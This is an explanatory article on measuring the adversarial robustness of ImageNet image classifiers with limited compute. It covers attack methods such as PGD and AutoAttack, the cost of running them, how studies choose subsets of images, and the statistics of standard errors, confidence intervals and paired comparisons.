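# Evaluating adversarial robustness on part of ImageNet: what limited compute allows one to conclude

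## What a robustness evaluation computes and why ImageNet makes it expensive

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the correct answer when someone deliberately alters its input slightly. In image classification, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice, yet it can make the model mislabel the image. Researchers measure robustness by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for a harmful alteration of each test image, and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark for this work, contains photographs in 1,000 classes and has a validation set of 50,000 images. Most evaluations attack only 1,000 or 5,000 of these images, because a strong attack runs each one through the model thousands of times.

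### Definitions

If a classifier f gives an image x its correct class y, an adversarial example for x is another image z that f assigns to a different class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that is a valid image, with every pixel value in the permitted range (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The unmodified x is the source image and ε is the perturbation limit. The usual distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 4/255 then means that each red, green or blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 4. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, an older benchmark of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Researchers chose these limits in earlier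 work so that an image's true label should not change within them.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit:

```
RA(f) = (1/N) · Σᵢ  min { 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]  :  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }
```

The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the altered image xᵢ + δ correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum is taken over every permitted alteration δ, so a single δ that causes an error sets the image's score to 0. Making no change is also permitted, so an image that the model already gets wrong scores 0 too. The formula then averages the scores over the N images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulated the problem this way, as an average over data of the worst case over perturbations, but with a continuous loss instead of a score of 0 or 1.

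Attack success rate describes the same outcome from the attacker's side. It is usually the percentage of images classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong under attack. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet model (one trained on adversarial examples) that classified 63.4% of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 27.6% under attack, which gives a success rate of 56.5% ((63.4 − 27.6) / 63.4). *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead counts every wrong answer among all test images, which would make the success rate 72.4%.

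Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the scores that come back, so they try changes and keep the ones that help. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, which takes one pass through the target per image. Attacks with less access are generally weaker. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks, so an evaluation with only the weaker attacks would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least 18 points.

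### An average that one can sample, a worst case that one can only search for

Limited compute affects the two halves of the formula differently. The average is as easy to estimate as it is in polling, because a random sample of images gives an unbiased estimate whose standard error shrinks as the sample grows.

The minimum is harder to compute. At the common input size of 224×224 pixels with three colours, δ has 150,528 components, and the attacker may set each of them anywhere within the limit. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time as the problem grows. Evaluations therefore search for adversarial examples. Finding one settles the question for that image, and anyone can check it with a single pass through the model. Finding none may mean that none exists or that the search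 was too weak. Mądry and colleagues conceded that one can never be certain that an attack has found the most harmful perturbation.

Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy for the images it ran on. Bounds from the other side exist, since certification methods can prove that no adversarial example lies within the limit, but they often fall far below the true value, and RobustBench leaves them out. The error of a subset evaluation then splits into two parts:

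```
measured RA − true RA on the full set = sampling error + weak-attack bias
```

Sampling error can raise or lower the measured robust accuracy. A sample that happens to contain many fragile images can push it below the true value for the full set, so the measurement is a strict upper bound for the attacked images but only an approximate one for the full set. Weak-attack bias, the overstatement caused by adversarial examples the attack missed, is never negative, and sampling more images does not reduce it.

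### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update rule, in the form that Mądry and colleagues use for the ℓ∞ limit, is

```
x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x(t), y) ) ]
```

L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Usually it is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The step size is α, and Π stands for projection back into the permitted region. One run goes like this:

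1. The attacker adds random noise, within the limit, to the source image.
2. A forward pass through the model yields the class scores and the loss.
3. A backward pass yields the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Each pixel value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values move by the same amount.
5. Any value that has left the permitted region goes back to the nearest permitted value.
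6. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, often 100.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the source image, the limit is 4 and the step size is 1. The random start puts it at 102. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 103, 104 and then 105, and the projection returns it to 104, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass per image. A restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point, in case the first run got stuck. Mądry and colleagues tested how much restarts matter by running PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of five images from MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, although they allowed that isolated perturbations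 with much higher loss might exist.

PGD, as people ran it, was weaker than the conjecture implied. Croce and Hein traced its failures to two causes. The first is the fixed step size, which suits only some models. The second is that when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction.

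### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. RobustBench adopted it as its standard evaluation. In order, the four are:

1. APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far. It makes one run of 100 steps.
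2. APGD-T, the same procedure aimed at particular wrong classes. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest on the source image. Its loss compares the score of the correct class with that of the target and divides by the spread among the top scores, so that rescaling the model's outputs cannot flatten the gradient.
3. FAB-T, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary to a target class, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps.
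4. Square Attack, a query attack that alters random square patches and keeps an alteration if it helps. It uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack first drops the images that the model already misclassifies. It then runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones (Melis, Scionis et al., 2025, *Less Is More?*). An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

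On the ImageNet model mentioned above, the four attacks run separately left robust accuracies of 31.0%, 27.7%, 28.4% and 46.8%, and together they left 27.6%. With 1,000 images, the other three attacks broke only one image that APGD-T had missed. The people who trained the model had reported 33.38%. Square Attack added at most one image here, but its purpose is to catch models whose gradients mislead an attacker. On one such CIFAR-10 model, tested by Melis and colleagues, running Square Attack after the other three raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

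### Counting the cost

The work in a gradient-based evaluation is a product:

```
attack steps = images × steps per run × runs per image (restarts or targets) × models
```

With these settings, AutoAttack runs 100 + 900 + 900 = 1,900 attack steps per image, plus 5,000 queries that each require a forward pass but no backward pass. The table shows the calculation for one model, assuming that every image survives to the end.

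| Images | PGD, one run of 100 steps | AutoAttack, attack steps | AutoAttack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 million | 5 million |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 9.5 million | 25 million |
| 50,000 | 5 million | 95 million | 250 million |

At this rate, comparing eleven models on the full set takes more than a billion attack steps. A study that trains its own models also needs compute for adversarial training.

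*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a different figure for AutoAttack, 4,900 attack steps. The settings instead add up to 1,900 without the queries and 6,900 with them. On five ImageNet models with robust accuracies between 56% and 60%, Pan and colleagues counted 4,795 to 5,106 forward passes and 1,183 to 1,257 backward passes per image. The figure of 4,900 is close to the average number of forward passes and may come from it.

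Both averages are consistent with the settings. FAB-T makes about two forward passes for every backward pass, so an image that survives every attack needs roughly 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes (arithmetic). Images that are misclassified early need far fewer, which lowers the averages. Measurements from different laboratories also agree closely. For the same CIFAR-10 model, Pan and colleagues' counts add up to 6,660 forward and backward passes combined per image, and Melis and colleagues counted 6,683 on a sample of 1,000 images.

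The evaluation therefore takes at most 1,900 attack steps plus 5,000 queries per image. Treating 4,900 as the number of attack steps overstates the gradient work by a factor of about 2.6 relative to this ceiling, and about 4 relative to the measured averages. Robust models take the most compute to test, because every image on which a model is robust needs all the steps and queries. An undefended model may lose nearly all its images to APGD-CE, within 100 steps each.

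### Why ImageNet costs more than CIFAR-10

Evaluating robustness takes more compute on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because each pass takes more compute and there are more classes and more images. The number of passes per image is about the same on both datasets. AutoAttack made between 4,641 and 5,810 forward passes per image for the thirty CIFAR-10 models that Pan and colleagues list.

A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 one. A convolutional network repeats the same operations at every position, so the same network would do about 49 times as much computation on the larger image. ImageNet networks reduce this by shrinking the image in their first layers, but the difference remains large. Larger images also take more memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so fewer images fit on a graphics card at once. Xie and colleagues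 ran their large-scale tests in batches of 32.

Model size also increases the compute required, but less uniformly. The most robust ImageNet models are large networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, but the leading CIFAR-10 models have grown too, to residual networks 70 layers deep and 16 times the standard width. Evaluation can now be slow even on a small dataset. Pan and colleagues report that AutoAttack takes about 115 hours on the top CIFAR-10 entry, using a single V100 graphics card.

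The 1,000 classes matter because some attacks compare the correct class with every alternative. The original, untargeted form of FAB computes the gradient of every class score at every step, so its computation and memory use grow in proportion to the number of classes. Croce and Hein found this prohibitive for ImageNet and switched to nine targets, which makes the computation and memory use independent of the number of classes. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. They are well chosen, though. On the ImageNet model above, APGD with nine targets left a robust accuracy of 27.7%, compared with 32.0% for the untargeted version with five restarts. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, still describe untargeted variants as fast but less effective and targeted ones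 as very effective but computationally demanding.

The full ImageNet set is also five times the size of CIFAR-10's test set, which has 10,000 images. In their main comparison, Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 images for ImageNet and the whole test set for every other dataset. Pan and colleagues followed RobustBench and attacked 5,000 ImageNet images. Xie and colleagues assembled a million images of their own, estimated that AutoAttack would take several months to run on them, and ran it on a random 10,000 instead.

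## How researchers choose and justify an ImageNet subset

Few studies attack all 50,000 validation images. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) grouped earlier studies by the number of ImageNet images from which they made adversarial examples, and 1,000 appeared to be the most common choice. They attributed the use of subsets to limited computing power and thought that only large industrial laboratories had enough to do without them. The 5,000 images of RobustBench have since become another common choice. Researchers also pick the images in different ways, some of which change the quantity that the result estimates, so readers need to know the selection method as well as the number of images to tell what a study measured.

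### Random draws and published lists

The simplest method is to draw images at random. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), on 1,000 images drawn at random from the validation set. Robust accuracy on such a sample estimates robust accuracy on the full set. They used only 100 of the 1,000 images to compute CLEVER, a measure that takes more compute and estimates the smallest change to an image that would cause a misclassification, without running an attack.

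RobustBench evaluates every model on the same 5,000 validation images, which Croce and colleagues drew at random once and identified in a published list. The list estimates the same quantity as a fresh draw would, but every model's result depends on that one draw. Using the same images makes it easier to compare models, but doesn't make the estimate of any model's absolute robustness more accurate. If the 5,000 images happen to be slightly easier than average, every entry on the leaderboard is slightly too high, and adding more models will not reveal the error.

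Publishing the image IDs lets everyone test on the same photographs, but the pixels can still differ slightly. Croce and colleagues noticed that a model's accuracy on unaltered images varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images in 5,000, between versions of the same software libraries, probably because the versions resize images slightly differently. They now prescribe the library versions but let each model keep its own resolution and cropping, which they treat as part of its design.

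*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of models, also used a random 5,000 ImageNet images, compared with the whole test set for CIFAR-10. It saved more compute by running only 35 attack implementations on ImageNet, down from 102 on CIFAR-10, and some of those left out had done poorly on CIFAR-10. This assumes that an attack that is weak on small images is also weak on large ones. The benchmark's own results give some reason to doubt this, because VFGA, an attack that changes only a few pixel values, succeeded on 94.4% of images on average on CIFAR-10 and on 63.6% on ImageNet. The attacks left out could have included one that does better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

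The NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences also produced a fixed set of 1,000 images with ImageNet labels, which many papers on transfer attacks have reused. The organisers assembled these images separately from the ImageNet validation set, so a result on them is not a statistical estimate for the full validation set. It applies to the validation set only if the two sets are about equally hard to attack.

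### Every k-th image

Another way to avoid choosing images by hand is to keep every k-th image of the validation set, in order. The best-known example is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019), which proves robustness instead of testing it with attacks. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority class as the answer. No alteration below a certain size can change that answer, and a larger majority raises that size. On one graphics card, classifying 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds per image for ImageNet and 15 seconds for CIFAR-10.

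Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. Their code can keep every k-th image, and k = 100 gives 500 of the 50,000. At the speeds they report, certifying those 500 images would take about 15 hours per model, compared with about 42 hours for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The full ImageNet set would take about 64 days.

Anyone can repeat this kind of selection without a list of IDs, and it works like a random draw if the order of the files is unrelated to how hard the images are. The validation set has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. If the files are in class order, however, taking every hundredth image samples only every second class, so the result estimates certified accuracy on 500 classes. Taking every fiftieth image would give one image from each class.

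*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses 500 ImageNet images, and it also reduces CIFAR-10 to 1,000 images. It uses 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of the earlier number, so the passes that Cohen and colleagues spent on 500 images would now cover about 5,000. Limited compute alone therefore does not explain why the number has stayed at 500, and convention is probably part of the reason.

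### Images that the model classifies correctly

Many researchers leave out images that the model already misclassifies, since it gets them wrong without any attack. Su and colleagues did this separately for each of their 18 models. Ozbulak and colleagues describe random sampling from the correctly classified images as common practice.

The result is then the usual attack success rate, which has a smaller denominator than robust accuracy. To convert one into the other, a reader needs the clean accuracy, meaning the share of images that the model classifies correctly without an attack:

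```
success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)
```

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 78% and a robust accuracy of 57%. Out of 1,000 images, it classifies 780 correctly without the attack and 570 of those correctly under attack. The attack has succeeded on 210 of 780 images, or about 27%. Cinà and colleagues divide by all 1,000 images and also count the 220 that the model misclassified without the attack, which gives 43%.

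The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A second model with a clean accuracy of 60% and a robust accuracy of 45% has an attack success rate of 25%, slightly better than the first model's 27%. But the first model has the higher robust accuracy, at 57%. The rankings can differ because success rate counts only the images a model classified correctly before the attack, while robust accuracy counts all images.

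A similar confusion arises when a study draws 1,000 images only from those the model classifies correctly. Accuracy on these images is 100% before the attack, so if the attack succeeds on 27% of them, a paper may report a robust accuracy of 73%. Multiplying this by the clean accuracy of 78% gives a robust accuracy of about 57% over all images, provided that the clean accuracy was measured on a representative set with the same preprocessing.

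### Images that every model classifies correctly

Transfer attacks call for a stricter rule. If the target model misclassifies the original photograph, its error on the altered version is not evidence that the attack worked. Studies that test many pairs of models therefore often keep only the images that every model classifies correctly. With seven models, Ozbulak and colleagues kept 19,025 validation images, about 38% of the full set. Su and colleagues, who tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 models, ran an additional experiment on the 327 of their 1,000 images that every model classified correctly.

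The rule also ensures that all models are tested on the same photographs. If images are instead dropped model by model, a more accurate model keeps more images, including difficult ones that the other models get wrong, so its success rate is measured on a harder set than theirs.

The drawback is that the least accurate model largely determines which images remain, because the set can include only images that model classifies correctly. The least accurate of Su and colleagues' 18 models, a very small network called MobileNet-0.25-128, has a clean accuracy of 41.5%. It should classify about 415 of 1,000 random images correctly, and 327 remained after filtering with all 18 models. The other 17 models therefore removed only about 90 more.

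This happens because the models tend to fail on the same images. If their errors were independent, the share of images that all 18 classify correctly would be the product of their accuracies, about 0.2%, or two images in 1,000. Because their errors overlap so much, an image that the weakest model classifies correctly is usually classified correctly by the others too. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 at 82.7%, should classify about 827 of the 1,000 images correctly. The filter discards about 500 of these, mostly because other models misclassify them, which has nothing to do with NASNet's robustness.

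A made-up example shows how this can affect a result. Models A, B and C are tested on the same 1,000 images, and A is the most accurate and C the least. The attack on A succeeds more often on images that B and C tend to misclassify.

| Images | Number | Attack on A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C correct | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| A and B correct, C wrong | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| A correct, B and C wrong | 200 | 140 (70%) |
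| A wrong | 200 | not attacked |

When A is tested alone, the attack succeeds on 360 of 800 images, or 45%. If the study also includes B and keeps only the images that both models get right, the attack's success rate against A falls to 220 out of 600, or 37%. Including C as well lowers it to 120 out of 400, or 30%, although neither A nor the attack has changed. The assumption behind the example is realistic, since Ozbulak and colleagues found that images are easier to attack when models are less sure of their answer. They call their own filtered experiment a "best-case analysis".

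After this filter, the conversion to robust accuracy no longer works, because nobody has attacked the discarded images that the model does get right. One can only give limits. If s is the share of images that pass the filter, p the success rate on them and c the model's clean accuracy, then

```
s × (1 − p)  ≤  robust accuracy  ≤  s × (1 − p) + (c − s)
```

The lower limit applies if the attack would succeed on every discarded image, and the upper limit if it would fail on all of them. For NASNet, with c = 82.7% and s = 32.7%, a transfer attack that succeeded on 30% of the filtered images would leave a robust accuracy between 23% and 73%, before accounting for sampling error. The same gap arises in Ozbulak and colleagues' study. It includes two vision transformers, which were among the most accurate models of the time, but tests them only on photographs that the much older AlexNet also classifies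 correctly.

Su and colleagues report that their results on the 327 images were consistent with their main results. Their conclusions are mostly about how models compare, for example that more accurate models can be fooled with smaller changes. The check supports these comparisons but gives much less support to any particular success rate, since a filter can shift all the rates without changing the order of the models.

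### A small set for development and a larger one for the result

Researchers evaluate a defence many times while designing it, and they often use few images until the design is final. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 128 test images for quick evaluations and 1,024 for detailed ones. During development they mostly ran the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, which accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, and they ran all four for a fuller check.

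Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not switch to a larger set for their final results. Because their models use randomness, they ran the last test with a slower, stronger version of AutoAttack made for such models. They used 128 images in most cases, 512 for some CIFAR-100 models and 1,024 for one CIFAR-10 model. Their best CIFAR-10 result was a robust accuracy of 78.13%, or 100 images out of 128. They compared this with 73.71% for the leading model on RobustBench, a difference equivalent to fewer than six of the 128 images.

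A designer who tries many variants on the same 128 images and keeps the best will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. If the final score comes from the same images, it will, on average, overestimate accuracy on the full test set. Drawing new images for the final test removes this bias and takes no extra compute. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not tune their models against the final attack, which guards against fitting a model to one attack but not, by itself, against fitting it to a small set of images.

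### The reasons that authors give

Researchers usually choose a subset because evaluating the full set takes too much compute. Croce and colleagues write that 50,000 images make it "infeasible to run expensive evaluations". In their timings, AutoAttack took 1.6 hours on 5,000 images with a ResNet-18, a small network, and one V100 graphics card. At that rate, the full set would take about 16 hours. One laboratory could manage that for one small model, but the evaluation has to be repeated for every entry on a leaderboard, and many entries are much larger and more robust models, which take longer to evaluate. Limited compute is a good reason to use fewer than 50,000 images in that situation, but it does not determine whether to use 500 or 5,000, or ensure that the subset is large enough to separate the models in the study.

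Precedent is the second common reason. Su and colleagues followed an earlier paper in computing CLEVER on 100 images, although they also mention how much computation it requires. Ozbulak and colleagues cite previous studies to justify keeping only the images that all models classify correctly, and when they examined random draws they chose 1,000 images because that number was so common. Following precedent makes results comparable if the images are the same. Copying only the number does little for comparability, because two independent random draws of 1,000 from the validation set have on average just 20 images in common (1,000 × 1,000 / 50,000). Precedent also doesn't show that the number was adequate for the earlier study or that it suits a new question. A sample large enough to tell a defended model from an undefended one may be too small to rank two good defences.

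Researchers also point out that their results are stable, but what this shows depends on what they varied. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack on the same 5,000 images with four random seeds, and the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, or about half an image. This test shows that randomness in the attack hardly affects the result, but a different 5,000 images could still give a noticeably different figure. Su and colleagues did change the images, but the 327 in their second experiment were part of the original 1,000, so any peculiarity of the first sample could carry over.

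A more informative check is to see whether older models with known results on the full test set score about the same on the subset. Researchers used this argument to justify the 512 images on which they tested DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model before classifying them. If the older models' scores barely change, the subset is probably not unusually easy or hard for models of that kind. It may still be unusually easy or hard for a new defence, which may fail on different images. The check also uses the same attack on the subset and the full set. If that attack misses adversarial examples, both scores will be too high but may still agree closely.

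## How precise an estimate from a random subset is

The error of an estimate from a subset of images can be calculated with a formula only if the images are drawn at random. For any model, the formula needs only the number of images and the share still classified correctly under attack. It covers only sampling error, so any bias from using a weak attack is additional to the errors given below.

### The standard error of robust accuracy

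Robust accuracy is an average of scores of 1 and 0, one for each image. Let p be its value on the full set. The score of a randomly drawn image lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

```
p · (1 − p)²  +  (1 − p) · p²  =  p(1 − p)
```

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

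```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

At a robust accuracy of 50%, a sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, the largest possible for that sample size. The standard error is 1.4 points at 30% or 70%, and 0.9 at 10%. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many images. About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For an attack success rate, the sample size is the number of images attacked, which is smaller than the number drawn if the study drops misclassified images.

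The scores are independent only if the same image can come up twice. Researchers normally draw without replacement, which makes the estimate slightly better than the formula suggests, because every new image removes some of the uncertainty about the full set. The size of this effect follows from the fact that the total score of all N images is fixed. If σ² = p(1 − p) is the variance of one score and c the covariance between the scores of two different draws, then drawing all N images must give a total with no variance at all:

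```
N·σ² + N(N − 1)·c = 0     so     c = −σ² / (N − 1)

variance of the mean of n images = ( n·σ² + n(n − 1)·c ) / n²
                                 = (σ² / n) · (N − n) / (N − 1)
```

The last factor is the finite-population correction, and the standard error is multiplied by its square root. For 5,000 of 50,000 images the square root is 0.95, so the correction reduces the standard error by only about 5%. The table gives the calculated standard errors at 50% robust accuracy, in percentage points.

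| Images | Standard error, uncorrected | 95% margin, uncorrected | Standard error, corrected for a set of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0 |

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still reports accuracies for robust ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 validation images, drawn at random without replacement. The figures come from an earlier benchmark, and the researchers checked them by rerunning the models on the same images. This check catches computational mistakes but cannot show whether the sample is unrepresentative, so the uncertainty of up to 1.6 points remains.

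### These 50,000 images or images like them

The last row of the table gives two values because a robustness figure can support two claims. One is that a model has 56% robust accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. For this claim, an evaluation that attacks all 50,000 images has no sampling error, and one that attacks 5,000 has the corrected standard error of 0.67 percentage points.

The other claim is that the model would score 56% on images collected and labelled in the same way. The 50,000 images are then a sample from a much larger supply, so a standard error of 0.22 points remains even after attacking all of them. No correction applies, because the supply has no fixed size. Papers that present a new defence usually make this broader claim, at least implicitly, because a defence is meant to work on other images too. The uncorrected column is therefore the safer default, though the choice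 makes little difference at 5,000 images or fewer.

An error bar can also describe something other than the choice of images. Authors completing the checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) are asked to state the source of variability behind each error bar and whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The source matters for robustness because the variation between attack seeds on RobustBench's images is only 0.01 points, compared with 0.7 points between random draws of images. An unexplained "± 0.01" would therefore be very misleading. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives standard deviations from nine values, obtained by evaluating each of three training runs three times on the full validation set. Its figure of 0.27 points for an improved ResNet-50 reflects variation between runs, not the choice of images.

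### Intervals, and attacks that never succeed

The usual 95% interval is the measured share p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with p̂ replacing the unknown p in the standard error. It works well for a few hundred images or more and a robust accuracy near the middle of the range, but it fails near 0% or 100%. For example, if a model correctly classifies 2 of 128 attacked images, the interval runs from −0.6% to 3.7%, although accuracy cannot be negative. The checklist warns against error bars that include impossible values.

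The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It contains every value of p for which the measured share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that value of p instead of from the measurement. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

```
centre     = ( p̂ + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

For 2 of 128 images, the interval runs from 0.4% to 5.5%. It always stays between 0% and 100%, and it is nearly the same as the usual interval when the estimate is near 50% and based on thousands of images.

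Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence was robust on 100 of 128 images. If those images are treated as a random sample of the test set, the calculated 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 84%. The earlier leading model's 73.71% falls inside that interval, so 128 images were too few to show that the new defence was better.

If an attack never succeeds, the standard error formula gives zero, which would suggest certainty. A better answer comes from asking how high the true success rate q could be without making the observation surprising. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

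```
q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3 / n
```

If an attack fails on all 128 images in a random subset, its success rate on the full set could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of images tested. If the attack fails on all of 1,000 images, the limit is 0.3%, or 150 images in a full set of 50,000. The limit applies only to the attack and settings tested.

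The rule also applies when the measured accuracy is zero. Croce and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained without any defence, with a robust accuracy of 0.00% on 5,000 images. Its robust accuracy against that attack on the full set could be as high as 0.06%, or about 30 images, which is close enough to zero for practical purposes.

### Comparing two models on the same images

In most papers, a model's robust accuracy matters less than whether it beats another model. If the two models are tested on different random samples, the variances of their sampling errors add up. For two models with robust accuracy near 56% on 5,000 images each, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 percentage point, so a one-point lead is no larger than the typical error.

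Using the same images for both models is a paired comparison, and it removes much of this error. An image that both models withstand, or that defeats both, says nothing about which is better. Only the images on which they differ count. Take two models with robust accuracies of 56% and 57% on the same 5,000 images, and suppose that they differ on 12% of them:

| | Model B correct under attack | Model B wrong |
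|---|---|---|
| Model A correct under attack | 2,525 | 275 |
| Model A wrong | 325 | 1,875 |

Let b be the number of images on which only model B is correct and c the number on which only model A is. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, here 50 images or one point. Each image contributes +1, −1 or 0 to it, so the standard error is

```
SE of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n  ≈  √( (b + c) / n² )
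```

With b + c = 600 this comes to 0.49 points, half of the unpaired figure. If the models' failures were unrelated, they would differ on about 49% of the images and pairing would not help. Pairing helps when the models fail on many of the same images, which they usually do.

McNemar's test turns this into a formal comparison. If the models were equally robust, each of the 600 images would be as likely to favour A as B, like 600 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

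```
z = (b − c) / √(b + c)  =  50 / √600  =  2.04
```

A fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided about 4% of the time, so the evidence for model B is just significant at the conventional 5% level. The unpaired calculation, with the same accuracies and number of images per model, gives z = 1.0 and a probability of 31%.

When the models differ on only a few images, exact coin-toss probabilities should replace z. Attacks, too, often differ on only a few images. On the 1,000 images of Croce and Hein's ImageNet model, APGD-T left 277 robust and FAB-T left 284. An unpaired comparison would treat this 0.7-point gap as noise, since its standard error is 2.0 points. But all four attacks together left 276 images robust, so APGD-T missed one image that some attack broke, and FAB-T missed eight. If both missed that one image, they differed on seven images, all in APGD-T's favor. If not, they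 differed on nine, eight of them in APGD-T's favor. The coin-toss probabilities for these two cases are 1.6% and 3.9% (arithmetic). APGD-T was probably the stronger attack on this model, although the two differed on at most nine images.

The calculation requires knowing the outcome for each image. Two papers may use the same 5,000 images, but if they publish only totals, a reader can't tell whether their models differ on 60 images or on 1,600. Totals do show how rarely two models would have to differ for a small lead to be convincing. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, report that a stronger attack during training raised the robust accuracy of a small network from 49.46% to 50.16% on RobustBench's images. That lead of 35 images is significant at the 5% level only if the two versions differ on no more than about 320 of the 5,000 images, or 6% (calculated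 from the published totals). For a larger network the gain was seven images, which is significant only if the two versions differ on no more than nine. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to agree that closely, and variation between training runs adds uncertainty.

### How many images a comparison needs

The same formulas can be used before a study to decide how many images to attack. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold. The true difference must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing δ for the difference and d for the share of images on which the models differ, the required numbers are

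```
paired:    n = 2.80² · d / δ²

unpaired:  n = 2.80² · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / δ²     for each model
```

A paired study needs about 9,400 images to detect the difference between models at 56% and 57% that differ on 12% of images. An unpaired study needs about 38,600 for each model, and two separate samples of that size would not fit into the validation set of 50,000 images. If the claim concerns only those 50,000 images, the finite-population correction lowers the paired figure to about 7,900.

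The next table gives the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a study of a given size can detect with 80% power. The figures are again for models near 56% that differ on 12% of images (arithmetic, uncorrected).

| Images per model | Same images | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With 5,000 shared images, a true difference of one point between two models is statistically significant only about 53% of the time. It was significant in the worked example above (z = 2.04), but a second random draw could easily have given z = 1.5. Finding no significant difference in a study of this size therefore doesn't show that the models are equal.

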